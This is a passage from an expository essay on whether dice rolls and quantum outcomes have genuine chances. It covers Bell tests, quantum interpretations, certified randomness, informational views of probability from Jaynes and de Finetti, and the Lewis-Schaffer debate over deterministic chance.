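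The missing digits matter in chaotic systems. After a billion steps of the doubling process described earlier, the output depends on the billionth binary digit of the starting value. If that digit had no value at the start, the starting state did not determine the output.

Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, propose replacing real numbers with quantities whose digits are not all fixed in advance. The first digits have definite values. Each of the next few has a propensity, an objective tendency to become 1 rather than 0, which might be 0.3 or 0.8. All later digits have a propensity of one-half and carry no information, so each quantity contains only finite information. As time passes, more digits take on values at random. Del Santo and Gisin decided against using only fractions because the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 would then have no length, and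 every digit would still be fixed in advance. Their proposal makes the same predictions as ordinary classical mechanics, so no experiment can distinguish the two. It does not explain when or how a digit becomes definite, which they call the "classical measurement problem".

Critics have attacked the argument at two points. Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, objects that it confuses a quantity with the number that describes it. A pencil has one length, but the number for it differs between centimetres and inches, and neither number is physically inside the pencil. Determinism requires the pencil to have a definite length, not to store an endless string of digits. This removes the most direct reason to think that real numbers imply infinite information, although Kwok leaves open how much information a definite length contains.

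Fraser and Miller (2025), in *From Classical to Quantum Indeterminacy, and Back*, grant for the sake of argument that a classical particle's position is defined only to a certain number of digits. They point out that this alone doesn't make its future undetermined, because the usual equations still apply and don't pick digits at random. To get indeterminism, Del Santo and Gisin have to add a rule for how digits become definite. The missing classical digits can also be filled in consistently without changing any prediction, but under mild assumptions a mathematical theorem rules this out for all the properties of a quantum system at once.

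The second objection is more damaging. It shows that a limit on information makes classical physics indeterministic only together with an extra assumption about randomness, though it doesn't prove that exact positions exist. Gisin himself notes that an added assumption can also make an indeterministic theory deterministic, since anyone can suppose that the starting state already contained all the later random results.

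The dispute has little bearing on an actual roll. Five bounces that each magnify an error 28 times magnify it about 16 million times in total, so only about 24 more binary digits of the starting position affect the result. The Bekenstein bound, the limit on information that Gisin cites, would allow a 4-gram die roughly 10³⁹ bits. Ordinary quantum uncertainty limits the die's position to far fewer, about 46 binary digits counted from half the die's width, and a few bounces don't make even that many matter.

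## Radioactive decay and other quantum outcomes as a comparison

Someone who could measure a die's initial conditions to the few dozen digits that matter could predict which face would land up. Physicists know of nothing they could measure that would let them make the same kind of prediction for a single radium atom or photon (a particle of light). Quantum outcomes are therefore the strongest candidates for events with a chance other than 0 or 1, although the experiments leave more room for determinism than people often suppose.

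### One atom and one photon

A radium atom's probability of decaying within a year is roughly 0.0004 however long the atom has already lasted, whereas Poincaré's insurance customers become more likely to die as they age. If *λ* is the rate of decay per year, an atom survives for *t* years with probability e^(−*λt*), which falls to one half after about 1,600 years. Nobody has found any difference between a radium atom that will decay tomorrow and one of the same kind that will last for millennia. The frequency of decay is nevertheless extremely stable. A gram of radium produces about 37 billion decays a second, and the count typically strays from its average by only about 200,000.

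A simpler example is a photon at a half-silvered mirror, which Vaidman uses as a quantum coin in *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*. The experimenter sends in photons one at a time, all with the same colour, direction and polarisation. Detectors find about half of them behind the mirror and half on the reflected path, in an order no one can predict.

In *Quantum dice*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2013) contrasts quantum systems with everyday objects. Marbles that start from the same place at the same velocity reach the same place a second later, and a precise enough machine could make a die land on the same face every time. Quantum systems give different results even when experimenters prepare them identically. His explanation, a minority view, is that each measurement acts on the particle in a slightly different, uncontrollable way, like a throw by hand. But he doesn't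 identify anything in a detector that an experimenter could adjust to determine the result.

The mirror alone doesn't determine which way a photon goes. If a second half-silvered mirror rejoins the two paths before any detector, the experimenter can adjust the path lengths so that every photon leaves on the same side. If each photon had simply taken one path at random, half would leave on each side. Quantum theory describes the photon with a wave function that follows both paths and changes according to a deterministic equation. Textbooks add the rule that a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to one result. This rule introduces the chance, and physicists disagree about what, if anything, it describes.

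### Bell's limit on hidden instructions

"Identically prepared" means only that the particles are alike in every respect that quantum theory describes. They might still differ in hidden variables, which are properties the theory leaves out. For example, each radium atom could contain its own clock that fixes when it will decay. No list of decay times could rule this out, provided the clocks had the right spread of settings.

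Physicists can use pairs of particles to test for hidden variables. They can prepare two electrons in an entangled state, meaning that one quantum state describes the pair and can't be split into a separate state for each. In one such state, measuring both electrons' spins along the same direction always gives opposite results. Each electron carrying instructions for how to respond to every possible measurement would explain this result, but in 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that such instructions can't reproduce all the predictions of quantum theory.

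The version that experimenters use most takes its name, CHSH, from Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. At each of two distant stations, A and B, a device chooses between settings 0 and 1, then records a result of +1 or −1. Suppose the particle at A carries the answers *x*₀ and *x*₁ for the two settings, and the particle at B carries *y*₀ and *y*₁. Then

*x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀ − *x*₁*y*₁ = *x*₀(*y*₀ + *y*₁) + *x*₁(*y*₀ − *y*₁)

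Since *y*₀ and *y*₁ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the whole expression is 2 or −2 for every pair. Each trial measures only one of the four products. But if the settings are chosen independently of the hidden answers, the products' averages over many trials can be combined in the same way, and the result, *S*, can't exceed 2.

With the best choice of directions, quantum theory gives an average of about 0.71 for each of the first three products and −0.71 for the last, so *S* is 2√2, or about 2.83. We can also count a trial as a success if the two results match, except when both settings are 1, in which case they must differ. The success rate is at most 75 per cent with hidden instructions, but can reach about 85 per cent under quantum theory.

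The argument assumes locality, meaning that the answer at A doesn't depend on the setting at B, but it doesn't assume determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) explains that the same limit applies if the hidden variables fix only a probability for each result, as long as those probabilities are local. A value of *S* above 2 is therefore evidence against local explanations, whether deterministic or not.

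### The Delft experiment of 2015

Earlier experiments had found values above 2, but each left at least one loophole. In some, the stations were close enough for a signal to pass between them during a trial. Others missed many of the particles, and those they detected might have been unrepresentative.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They used electrons in two diamonds, 1,280 metres apart on the campus of Delft University of Technology. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance. Each station picked a random setting and finished reading its electron's spin in less time than that, so information about one station's setting could not reach the other before the reading was complete. They counted every trial in which a separate signal showed that the electrons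 were entangled.

The experiment completed 245 trials in 220 hours and found *S* = 2.42 ± 0.20. Of those trials, 196 (80 per cent) succeeded. The probability that a local theory would do at least as well by luck is at most 0.039, which is fairly weak evidence for such a large claim. The case became much stronger when others repeated the test. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) notes that two groups using photons reported violations less than three months later.

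These experiments rule out local hidden variables if the choice of measurement settings is independent of those variables. No experiment can fully prove that independence. Hensen and colleagues could exclude theories in which the settings become fixed up to 690 nanoseconds before they are recorded, but not ones in which they become fixed much earlier.

### Which theories survive

The surviving theories disagree about whether anything determined the result in advance.

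| Theory | Is the result determined? | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook quantum mechanics, usual reading | No | A basic rule about measurements |
| Collapse theories | No | Random jumps in the law of motion |
| Bohmian mechanics | Yes | The spread of particles' starting positions |
| Many-worlds | Yes, but every result occurs | Uncertainty about which world one is in |
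| Superdeterminism | Yes | Ignorance of hidden variables linked to the settings |

Collapse theories replace the textbook rule about measurement with random jumps that happen whether or not anyone measures. In the version that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986, a single particle undergoes a jump about once every 300 million years. A 4-gram die contains so many particles that it would undergo more than 200 million jumps a second, which would explain why nobody sees a die in two places at once.

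Unlike most rival interpretations, collapse theories make slightly different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics. The jumps should make charged particles emit faint X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for these X-rays with a tank of liquid xenon under an Italian mountain. Their limits on the extra radiation were tight enough to exclude, for the first time, parameter values in the originally proposed range for one leading collapse model, though other values remain possible.

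In Bohm's theory, particles follow definite paths. Suppose an electron travels along a line towards a barrier that lets half of its wave through. Paths on a line can't cross, so an electron in the front half of the wave passes the barrier and one in the back half bounces off. The electron's starting position decides the result, as speed and spin do on Keller's map of coin tosses.

The electron differs from the coin because measuring its position changes the wave that guides it. If the measurement finds the electron in the front half, the new wave is shorter. It also splits at the barrier, and the observer again doesn't know which part contains the electron. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí show in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* that this limit on what the observer can know is general, and that better technology can't reduce it.

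The probabilities in Bohm's theory raise the same difficulty as those for coins, because they depend on an assumption about how starting positions are spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* compares this spread to the equilibrium of a gas and describes its justification as still controversial. Landsman (2022), in *Bohmian Mechanics is Not Deterministic*, argues that the theory needs an outside source of randomness to explain why long runs of results look patternless. This is a fair objection to the claim that the theory fully explains randomness, but the theory is still deterministic because its laws and the exact starting state fix every result.

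In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wave function never collapses. After the photon meets the mirror and detectors, there is one world in which the detector behind the mirror clicks and another in which the other detector clicks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) assigns each world a "measure of existence" in place of a probability. If the mirror reflects one photon in three, there are still two kinds of result, but their measures are one-third and two-thirds.

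If both results are certain to occur, it is hard to see what those numbers are probabilities of. Vaidman imagines an experimenter who takes a sleeping pill before the photon arrives. One successor then wakes in each world, and neither knows which world they are in until they look. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, find a similar uncertainty in ordinary measurements, after the worlds split but before the observer registers the result. But Vaidman accepts that the experimenter has no such ignorance before the split. His *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation?* (2022) therefore postulates the link between measure and probability, and treats the probability as a reflection of ignorance, not chance in nature.

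Superdeterminism keeps both locality and hidden variables by giving up the assumption that the detector settings are independent of those variables. A discussion on Physics Forums quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's definition, in which the hidden variables that fix the results are correlated with the detector settings. In the Delft experiment, the electrons' hidden variables would have had to be correlated with the output of random number generators more than a kilometre apart. Aaronson objects in *On tardigrades, superdeterminism, and the struggle for sanity* that this requires the universe to have started in a finely tuned state that hides the truth from experimenters. Defenders reply that such objections rest on experience with classical systems. Aaronson's objection doesn't refute superdeterminism, but dropping the independence assumption could also explain away almost any controlled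 experiment, including a test of whether a die is fair.

Physicists have not settled the matter. More than 1,100 researchers answered a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, which Scientific American reprinted as *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. The Copenhagen interpretation, which is close to the textbook view, had the most support, at 36 per cent. Many-worlds had 15 per cent, Bohmian mechanics 7 and collapse theories 4, while 17 per cent thought quantum mechanics describes only what people know. Only 24 per cent believed their preferred interpretation was correct.

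### Random numbers with a certificate

Bell tests can show that nobody could have predicted their results, though they don't settle whether those results were determined. The University of Colorado and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use such tests in a public service that broadcasts random numbers. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues describe how it works in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024), which *Nature* published in June 2025. For each broadcast, the equipment runs 15 million Bell trials in about a minute, with photons at two stations 110 metres apart. If the correlations are strong enough, a program certifies at least 820 bits of unpredictability in the results, meaning that the best possible guesser would get the whole record right with a probability of at most 1 in 2⁸²⁰. The program then distils the results into 512 nearly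 uniform bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded.

The certificate assumes that no signal can travel faster than light, that the settings are independent of the equipment, that the timings and distances are accurate, and that the recorders log the true results. It doesn't require trust in the photon source.

NIST stated in its announcement that scientists had proved Einstein wrong about whether nature is random. That claim goes further than the certificate, which establishes only that the results are unpredictable. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024) point out in *Notes to Bell's Theorem* that certified randomness is compatible with determinism. In Bohm's theory, the setting at one station can instantly affect the result at the other, and someone who knew the particles' exact positions could use this to send messages faster than light. If such messages are impossible,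 nobody can have that knowledge, so nobody can predict the results better than the quantum probabilities allow, even if they are determined.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, certified random bits from a remote quantum computer without a Bell test. They sent it randomly generated calculations and required a 56-bit string in reply to each. The computer took 2.2 seconds per reply on average, while Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds for an exact simulation. The researchers later checked 1,522 of the 30,010 replies on supercomputers. On a scale where perfect quantum replies score about 1 and unrelated strings about 0, these scored 0.32, enough to certify 71,313 bits of unpredictability.

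That figure assumes an opponent with at most four times Frontier's computing power and no better methods of faking replies than those already known. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that certificates of this kind can't be trusted, partly because they rely on extrapolating from small calculations to large ones and partly because a dishonest supplier could fake the quantum advantage. Liu and colleagues checked replies to full-size calculations, which largely resolves the concern about extrapolation. An unknown shortcut for faking replies is still possible, so this certificate has weaker support than the Colorado one.

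Both methods need some random choices to begin with, which makes them look circular. Liu, Niroula and colleagues reduced this problem in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) by turning bits that could be biased or correlated into nearly perfect random ones. They still had to assume that the original bits were partly unpredictable, and that no opponent could simulate the quantum computer in about 30 milliseconds.

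### What better measurement can do

Some information improves a forecast of when an atom will decay. If an atom turns out to be radium-223 instead of the common radium-226, its probability of decaying within a year rises from 0.0004 to almost 1, because half of all radium-223 atoms decay within about 11 days. But once physicists know the type and state of an atom's nucleus, no further known measurement helps them predict whether that atom will decay early or late.

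As instruments measure a die's throw more precisely, the result becomes easier to predict, until most ordinary rolls are almost certain. If Bohm's theory is correct, the moment an atom decays is just as determined as the face the die lands on, but the theory rules out any instrument that could predict the decay with similar certainty.

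## A die under a cup and an uncomputed digit of pi

A player shakes a die in a cup, turns the cup over on the table and leaves it there. Once the die has come to rest, no later event, quantum or otherwise, affects which face is on top. Most people would still accept the same odds on a six as before the throw.

The player's credence in a six was one-sixth before the throw, and it remains one-sixth while the cup hides the die. Suppose the player then glimpses only the middle of the upper face. On a standard die, the 1, 3 and 5 have a dot there, while the 2, 4 and 6 don't. Seeing no dot rules out three faces and raises the player's credence in a six to one-third, while seeing a dot lowers it to zero. Before looking, the player thinks a dot and no dot equally likely, so the average of the two possible credences is still one-sixth. The die hasn't moved, and anyone who hasn't looked still has a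 credence of one-sixth.

Even people who believe in objective chances can agree that this one-sixth is only a credence. In Lewis's labyrinth, the chance of reaching the centre becomes 1 on arrival, and by the same reasoning the chance of a six is 0 or 1 once the die has landed. People disagree about the one-sixth before the throw. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky all held that this earlier one-sixth also describes information.

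### Probability as a state of information

In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) uses "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating something in one's own mind as a property of nature. People either mistake what they have imagined for something real or conclude from their own ignorance that the matter is undecided in nature. Someone who says that the die under the cup is still undecided makes the second mistake.

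Jaynes argues that probabilities don't have to follow physical causes. Suppose a detector has counted ten radioactive decays in ten minutes. If the source's strength was constant, the probability that none came in the first minute is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, however strong the source is. Its strength affected how many decays occurred, but once we know the total, it doesn't help us work out when they came. This shows that some probabilities express logical connections between pieces of information. A believer in chance can accept that, since the decays, like the covered die, are in the past.

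In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability* (reproduced with comments in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist*), de Finetti compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. For him, only uncertainty mattered, whether about the future, a forgotten past, or something a person could calculate but hasn't, and it made no difference whether the process was deterministic. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, stresses that de Finetti was rejecting probability as a property of things, not probability itself. Jaynes, according to Costa, thought that two rational people with the same information should ideally arrive at the same probabilities, which is more agreement than de Finetti asked for.

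Yudkowsky restated the view for a general audience in *Probability is in the Mind* (2008). He imagines a robot that watches a machine prepare to toss a coin and predicts the result with 90 per cent accuracy, while a human bystander can only give each side a 50 per cent chance. He concludes that there is no "real probability", only different states of partial information.

He also gives an example with cards. Someone draws two cards from the aces and twos of hearts and spades. If they truthfully answer yes to "Do you have at least one ace?", the probability that they have both aces is one-fifth, because five of the six possible pairs contain an ace. If they answer yes to "Do you have the ace of spades?", it is one-third. They may be holding the same two cards in both cases, so the probability can't be a property of the cards.

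### Jaynes's jar lid

In 1946 the statistician Harald Cramér wrote that the probabilities of a die's faces should count as physical constants of that die. Jaynes attacked this idea in *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), a draft chapter of his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. He used the metal lid of a pickle jar as a biased coin, because its rim put its centre of gravity 0.12 inches off-centre. He counted the inside of the lid as heads, tossed it about six feet up and let it land on a linoleum floor.

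| How Jaynes tossed the lid | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wobbling without turning over, inside up | 100 | 99 |
| Wobbling without turning over, outside up | 50 | 0 |
| Spinning on its edge | 100 | 0 |
| Turning end over end | 100 | 54 |

Jaynes was trying to control the results, and he largely succeeded after only ten practice tosses with each method. If a person can move the frequency of heads from 0 to 99 per cent by changing the toss, that frequency isn't a property of the lid alone.

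Someone could reply that the chance belongs to the lid together with a particular way of tossing it. Jaynes answered that once we understand the mechanism, the probability of an outcome is just the probability of the initial conditions that produce it. Those conditions have causes too, so each time we understand more of the process, the supposed physical probability moves back to earlier causes.

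That retreat might end at an event without an earlier cause, such as the decay of a radium atom. Jaynes rejected this possibility too. He accused quantum physicists of giving up the search for causes, and predicted that every schoolchild would know the true causes within a century. This is the weakest part of his case. Physicists have searched for hidden causes with Bell tests, and have ruled out local ones if the measurement settings are independent of them. Jaynes was right that no experiment can prove that an event has no cause, but this doesn't show that quantum probabilities describe ignorance. His argument is much stronger for dice, because mechanics explains what makes a die land as it does.

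### Why people agree on one-sixth

If one-sixth describes only what people know, it is surprising that so many of them agree on it. De Finetti required credences to be coherent, which means that nobody could use them to set up bets that the person holding them is certain to lose. Someone with a credence of one-fifth in every face would pay 20 pence, for each face, for a ticket that returns £1 if it comes up. Tickets on all six faces cost £1.20, and only one can win. However, a person can coherently have a credence of one-half in a six and one-tenth in each other face, so coherence alone does not explain the agreement. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* discusses the objection that his view permits beliefs most people would call crazy.

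Jaynes used symmetry to justify the probability of one-sixth. Suppose someone repaints a symmetrical die so that the 6 is where the 1 was, and all the other numbers rotate with it. The numbers don't affect the forces on the die, so a person who doesn't know how it was lying before the throw has the same information about the repainted die as about the original. That person should therefore give a six the same probability on both. Since a rotation can move any face to the place of any other, every face must have a probability of one-sixth. This reasoning depends on knowing that the die is symmetrical.

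People trust this kind of knowledge more than a surprising run of results. Jaynes imagined telling the mathematician William Feller that he had dealt 1,000 hands of bridge, shuffling fairly each time, and got the seven of clubs in every one. The probability of this is about 1 in 10⁶⁰², and Feller would have concluded that Jaynes was lying. Where a card ends up depends on how the dealer handles it, not on the number printed on its face.

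A die's symmetry isn't enough by itself to justify assigning each face a probability of one-sixth, because that reasoning fails for a player who saw how the die was lying before the throw. Real dice are also never perfectly symmetrical, so the reasoning supports exactly one-sixth only for somebody who doesn't know which faces the imperfections favour.

### Why frequencies match it

Symmetry gives a credence for one throw, and this need not be a forecast of the long-run frequency. Suppose a player knows that a die lands on one face half the time and on each of the others a tenth of the time, but doesn't know which face it favours. The player's credence in a six on the next throw is

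⅙ × ½ + ⅚ × ⅒ = ⅙

Yet this player is certain that the frequency of sixes will settle near one-half or one-tenth, not one-sixth. If the first throw is a six, their credence in another rises to 0.30. To expect a frequency of one-sixth, they would have to believe that every sequence of throws is equally probable. As Jaynes points out, that takes much more knowledge than is needed to think the six faces equally probable on a single throw. It requires knowing that neither the die nor the throwing favours any face, and that one result doesn't influence the next.

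De Finetti showed how someone without that knowledge can learn from the throws. He considered people who think that the order of the results doesn't matter, so that any two lists with the same number of each face are equally probable. Such people treat the throws as exchangeable. If they do this for runs of every length, de Finetti's theorem shows that their credences are the same as if each face had a fixed but unknown probability and the throws were independent. For sixes, the probability of any particular list with *k* sixes in *n* throws is an average of

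*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over possible values of *p*, weighted by how plausible the person finds each one. They can talk about an unknown probability *p* without believing that the die has one.

This also explains why people with different opinions come to agree. Suppose two players both start with a credence of one-sixth in a six, but the second is much more confident that the die is fair. After *k* sixes in *n* throws, the first player's credence is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 6) and the second's is (*k* + 100)/(*n* + 600). If a fifth of the throws are sixes, their credences are 0.197 and 0.170 after 60 throws, and 0.200 and 0.197 after 6,000.

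A judgement of exchangeability can be wrong. For example, the order of coin tosses matters slightly when people start each toss from the side on which the coin last landed. The theorem also explains only why credences come to match frequencies, not why the frequencies are stable. To explain that stability, Jaynes himself turned to mechanics and the spread of launches. How people throw dice is a physical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so the informational view needs such facts to explain its success. Its supporters can accept those facts without calling any of them a probability.

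### A digit nobody has computed

Lifting the cup settles a bet on the covered die, but no such observation can settle a bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes that digit, and anyone can write down a procedure for finding it, so only the computation is missing. A credence of one-tenth in each possible value still seems right. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) observes that if a reliable source revealed only that the digit was odd, it would be natural to give one-fifth each to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

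The known digits support this. *Digits of pi* (2025) reports Peter Trueb's 2016 analysis of about 22.46 trillion digits, in which the frequency of every digit was within two standard deviations of one-tenth. Each digit's count was therefore within 3 million of the expected count, which is about 2.25 trillion. This doesn't prove that the pattern continues. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that nobody had ruled out the possibility that every digit after the 10¹⁰⁰th is a 7 or an 8.

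Pi is also a problem for the informational view. A player's knowledge of the covered die is consistent with six results, but the definition of pi is consistent with only one digit. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what a person accepts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this leaves no room for uncertainty about whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys accepted a similar conclusion about *e*, writing that its 10,000th figure was either certain to be a 5 or certain not to be, though nobody knew which. In his comments for Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers asks why we should take all of mathematics into account for the digit, but not all of physics for a coin toss.

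*Logical Induction* (2016) avoids this problem by setting a weaker standard for the reasoner. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's credences as share prices. No trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited amount should be able to make unlimited profits at those prices. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, a reasoner who meets this standard learns to price "the *n*th digit is a 7" at about 10 cents for large *n*. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), it was unknown whether anyone could beat random guessing at the *n*th digit without a computation that takes at least on the order of *n* steps. The informational view can therefore cover pi, but only if a person's information includes what they have worked out, and not everything that follows from what they know.

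### Carroll's bet on the millionth digit

At a workshop in January 2011, the physicist Sean Carroll used pi to argue against the claim that all successful practical probabilities of physical events come from quantum fluctuations. People could bet on the millionth digit at odds based on a probability of one-tenth, although quantum fluctuations play no part in determining that digit.

Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness comes from choosing which digit to bet on. Suppose a bet pays the value of the digit minus 4.5, so it pays nothing on average if all ten digits are equally common. Someone who knows pi well could choose only positions where the digit is 1, making the average payout −3.5. The bet is fair only if the choice of position is unrelated to the value of the digit. In slides for a 2019 talk, Albrecht traces that choice to quantum noise in a person's neurons, either directly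 or through the timing of the keypress that starts a random number generator.

They are right that the way of choosing matters, but the choice doesn't have to be random. A person could bet on all of Trueb's digits in order, and the average payout would be within 0.00001 of zero. Quantum events may have influenced the decision to use that rule, but a deterministic process leading to the same rule would give the same result. Quantum randomness isn't sufficient either. If every digit beyond a certain point were a 7 or an 8, choosing positions there with a perfect quantum device would never produce a 3. The bets are fair because the digits are evenly spread and the bettors' choices are unrelated to them, and neither condition requires quantum noise.

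Albrecht and Phillips could respond that a credence in one particular digit is a "probability of belief", which the slides distinguish from physical randomness. Their claim would then not cover Carroll's example, but they would have to accept that some probabilities without a quantum source still guide bets successfully.

Pi also weakens a common argument for chance in dice. Its known digits look patternless and have stable frequencies that match people's credences, yet the chance of any digit having a given value was always 0 or 1. A similar record from a die therefore can't by itself show that its rolls had chances of one-sixth.

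## Whether a determined roll can have a chance of one sixth

A record of past rolls can't settle whether dice have chances of one-sixth, so suppose that the universe is fully deterministic and contains a casino. Sixes still come up in about a sixth of the rolls, and players still lose at the usual rate. An incompatibilist holds that each roll has a chance of either 0 or 1 of showing a six, while a compatibilist holds that it can also have a chance of one-sixth.

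Suppose, as a toy model, that a die can leave the hand in only twelve exact states. The laws of mechanics determine that states 1 and 2 lead to a one, states 3 and 4 to a two, and so on up to states 11 and 12, which lead to a six. The players cannot tell these states apart, so they describe all of them as "a vigorous throw". On this throw, the die leaves the hand in state 11, so it will show a six.

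### Lewis's Principal Principle

Lewis thought that a chance, whatever else it is, must be able to guide a reasonable person's credences. In full, his Principal Principle concerns a person who starts with reasonable credences and then learns that the chance of an outcome, at a certain time, is *x*. If all their other evidence is admissible at that time, their credence in the outcome should also be *x*. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, writes this as

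*C*(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*

where *C* is any reasonable credence function from before the person had evidence, *A* is the outcome, *X* is the statement that the chance of *A* is *x*, and *E* is the other evidence. The vertical bar means "given".

Evidence is admissible if it is relevant to the outcome only because it is evidence about the chance. The shape of a die and the record of its past rolls are admissible, because a bettor who already knows that the chance of a six is one-sixth can ignore them. A film of the die after it has landed is inadmissible, because it shows the result directly. Someone who has seen a six on that film should be certain of the six, even if they know that its chance before the throw was one-sixth.

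Lewis didn't define admissibility completely, but he suggested that all facts about the past, and all facts about how chances depend on the past, are normally admissible. Handfield and Wilson stress that he set no limit on their detail. Before a coin toss, he included every fact about the coin and the tosser, "no matter how hard it might be to discover". With these facts in place of *E*, the principle becomes

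Ch(*A*) = *C*(*A* | *H* and *L*)

where *H* is the complete history up to that time and *L* is the laws. The chance of an outcome is then the credence that a reasonable person would have if they knew the whole past and all the laws.

Lewis and the philosopher Karl Popper denied that a determined event can have a chance between 0 and 1. Popper wrote in 1982 that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". In 1986 Lewis considered how a coin's chance of heads could be 50 per cent if it is also either 0 or 1, and answered that "it can't be done". Glynn objects that philosophers have often assumed this view without arguing for it.

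### Schaffer's argument from credence

Schaffer's argument in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007) rests on the premise that a number counts as a chance only if it plays the role of a chance, which he describes through six links.

| Linked to | What the link requires of a chance |
|---|---|
| Credence | It guides the credence of a reasonable person who knows it |
| Possibility | It is above 0 only for something that can still happen |
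| Time | It lies between 0 and 1 only for future events |
| Intrinsicness | It is the same for exact duplicates of a set-up |
| Laws | It follows from the laws and the history so far |
| Causation | If it helps explain how a cause led to an effect, it concerns an event between the two |

According to Glynn, Schaffer finds a conflict with determinism in the links to credence, possibility and laws, and no problem with the other three.

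The argument from credence uses Lewis's second formula. Suppose tonight's throw has a one-sixth chance of showing a six. Its history includes the release in state 11, and under the laws, state 11 leads to a six. A reasonable person who knew both facts would have a credence of 1 in a six, so by the formula the chance is 1, which contradicts the assumption. If the die had left the hand in state 3, the same reasoning would give a chance of 0.

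Glynn, following the philosopher Carl Hoefer, replies that the fault is in the second formula, not the original principle. The exact launch state reveals the result just as the film does, without providing information about a chance of one-sixth, so it is inadmissible by Lewis's own definition. The original principle still requires a credence of one-sixth from someone who knows that the chance is one-sixth and whose only other evidence is that the throw was vigorous.

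Schaffer objects, in a passage that Handfield and Wilson quote, that anyone who sets their credences by such a chance will endorse bets they know they will lose. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and pays £6 if tonight's die shows a two. That price is fair if the probability is one-sixth, but a person who knew about state 11 would know the ticket was going to lose. Handfield and Wilson answer that this person has further evidence and should use it, and that the principle does not require them to ignore it. Glynn also finds it plausible that someone who knew the complete history and all the laws should follow the chance of 0 or 1.

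This removes the contradiction, but the concession about the fully informed person gives the incompatibilist a reason to reserve the word "chance" for a probability that no further knowledge of the past could improve on. One-sixth is not such a probability in the deterministic casino, though it could be if nothing at release determined how a die would land.

### Schaffer's argument from possibility

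An outcome with a chance above 0 should be able to happen. Under Schaffer's version of this rule, an outcome that now has a chance above 0 must occur in some possible world (a complete way that things could have gone) with the same laws as ours and the same history up to now. In every world with the same history, the die in tonight's throw leaves the hand in state 11, and with the same laws, it then shows a six. No such world has a two, so the chance of a two is 0. The same holds for the one, three, four and five, so the six has a chance of 1.

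Compatibilists reply that the rule demands too close a match between worlds, and they relax it in two ways. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, and Handfield and Wilson require the worlds to share only a coarsely described history. A world where the die left the hand in state 3 and showed a two then qualifies, because it also contains a vigorous throw. Glynn requires the worlds to share the whole history, including state 11, but only the laws of the level to which the chance belongs. A two then needs to occur only in some world where the familiar regularities about dice hold but the microscopic laws are different. The first way is closer to what players mean when they say that the die could have shown a two. They mean that it might have left the hand slightly differently, not that mechanics might have been false.

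Glynn defends the looser rule with a case that also works for dice. Suppose that quantum events gave tonight's throw a one-in-a-trillion chance of not showing a six. Under Schaffer's rule, the other five faces could have a combined chance of five-sixths only because of that tiny possibility. If it disappeared, their combined chance would drop from five-sixths to 0, which Glynn finds implausible. But for an incompatibilist, the chance of not rolling a six was one in a trillion from the start, so it falls to 0 without any great jump.

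Eagle (2019) concludes in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* that the argument about possibility ends in stalemate. The meaning of "possible" depends on context, as the meaning of "can" does. Someone with a normal larynx who never learned Finnish can speak it in one sense and can't in another. Both sides agree that whatever has a chance must be possible. Compatibilists treat the scientific probability of one-sixth as a chance and infer that a two must be possible in some sense. Incompatibilists start from the sense of "possible" in which the exact past and the laws rule out a two, and infer that the one-sixth can't be a chance. Both arguments are valid, but neither gives the other side a reason to change its starting point.

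Eagle therefore reformulates the challenge without the word "possible". If a roll has some chance of showing a six and some chance of not showing one, the result can't already be settled. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws seem to settle everything that comes later, so tonight's roll would be both settled and unsettled. Coarse descriptions help less here, because state 11 settles the result whether or not anyone mentions it. Eagle thinks compatibilists can avoid this contradiction, but only by denying that the past and the laws always settle what they determine. The most developed way of denying this depends on a particular view of what laws are.

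### Laws and chances at more than one level

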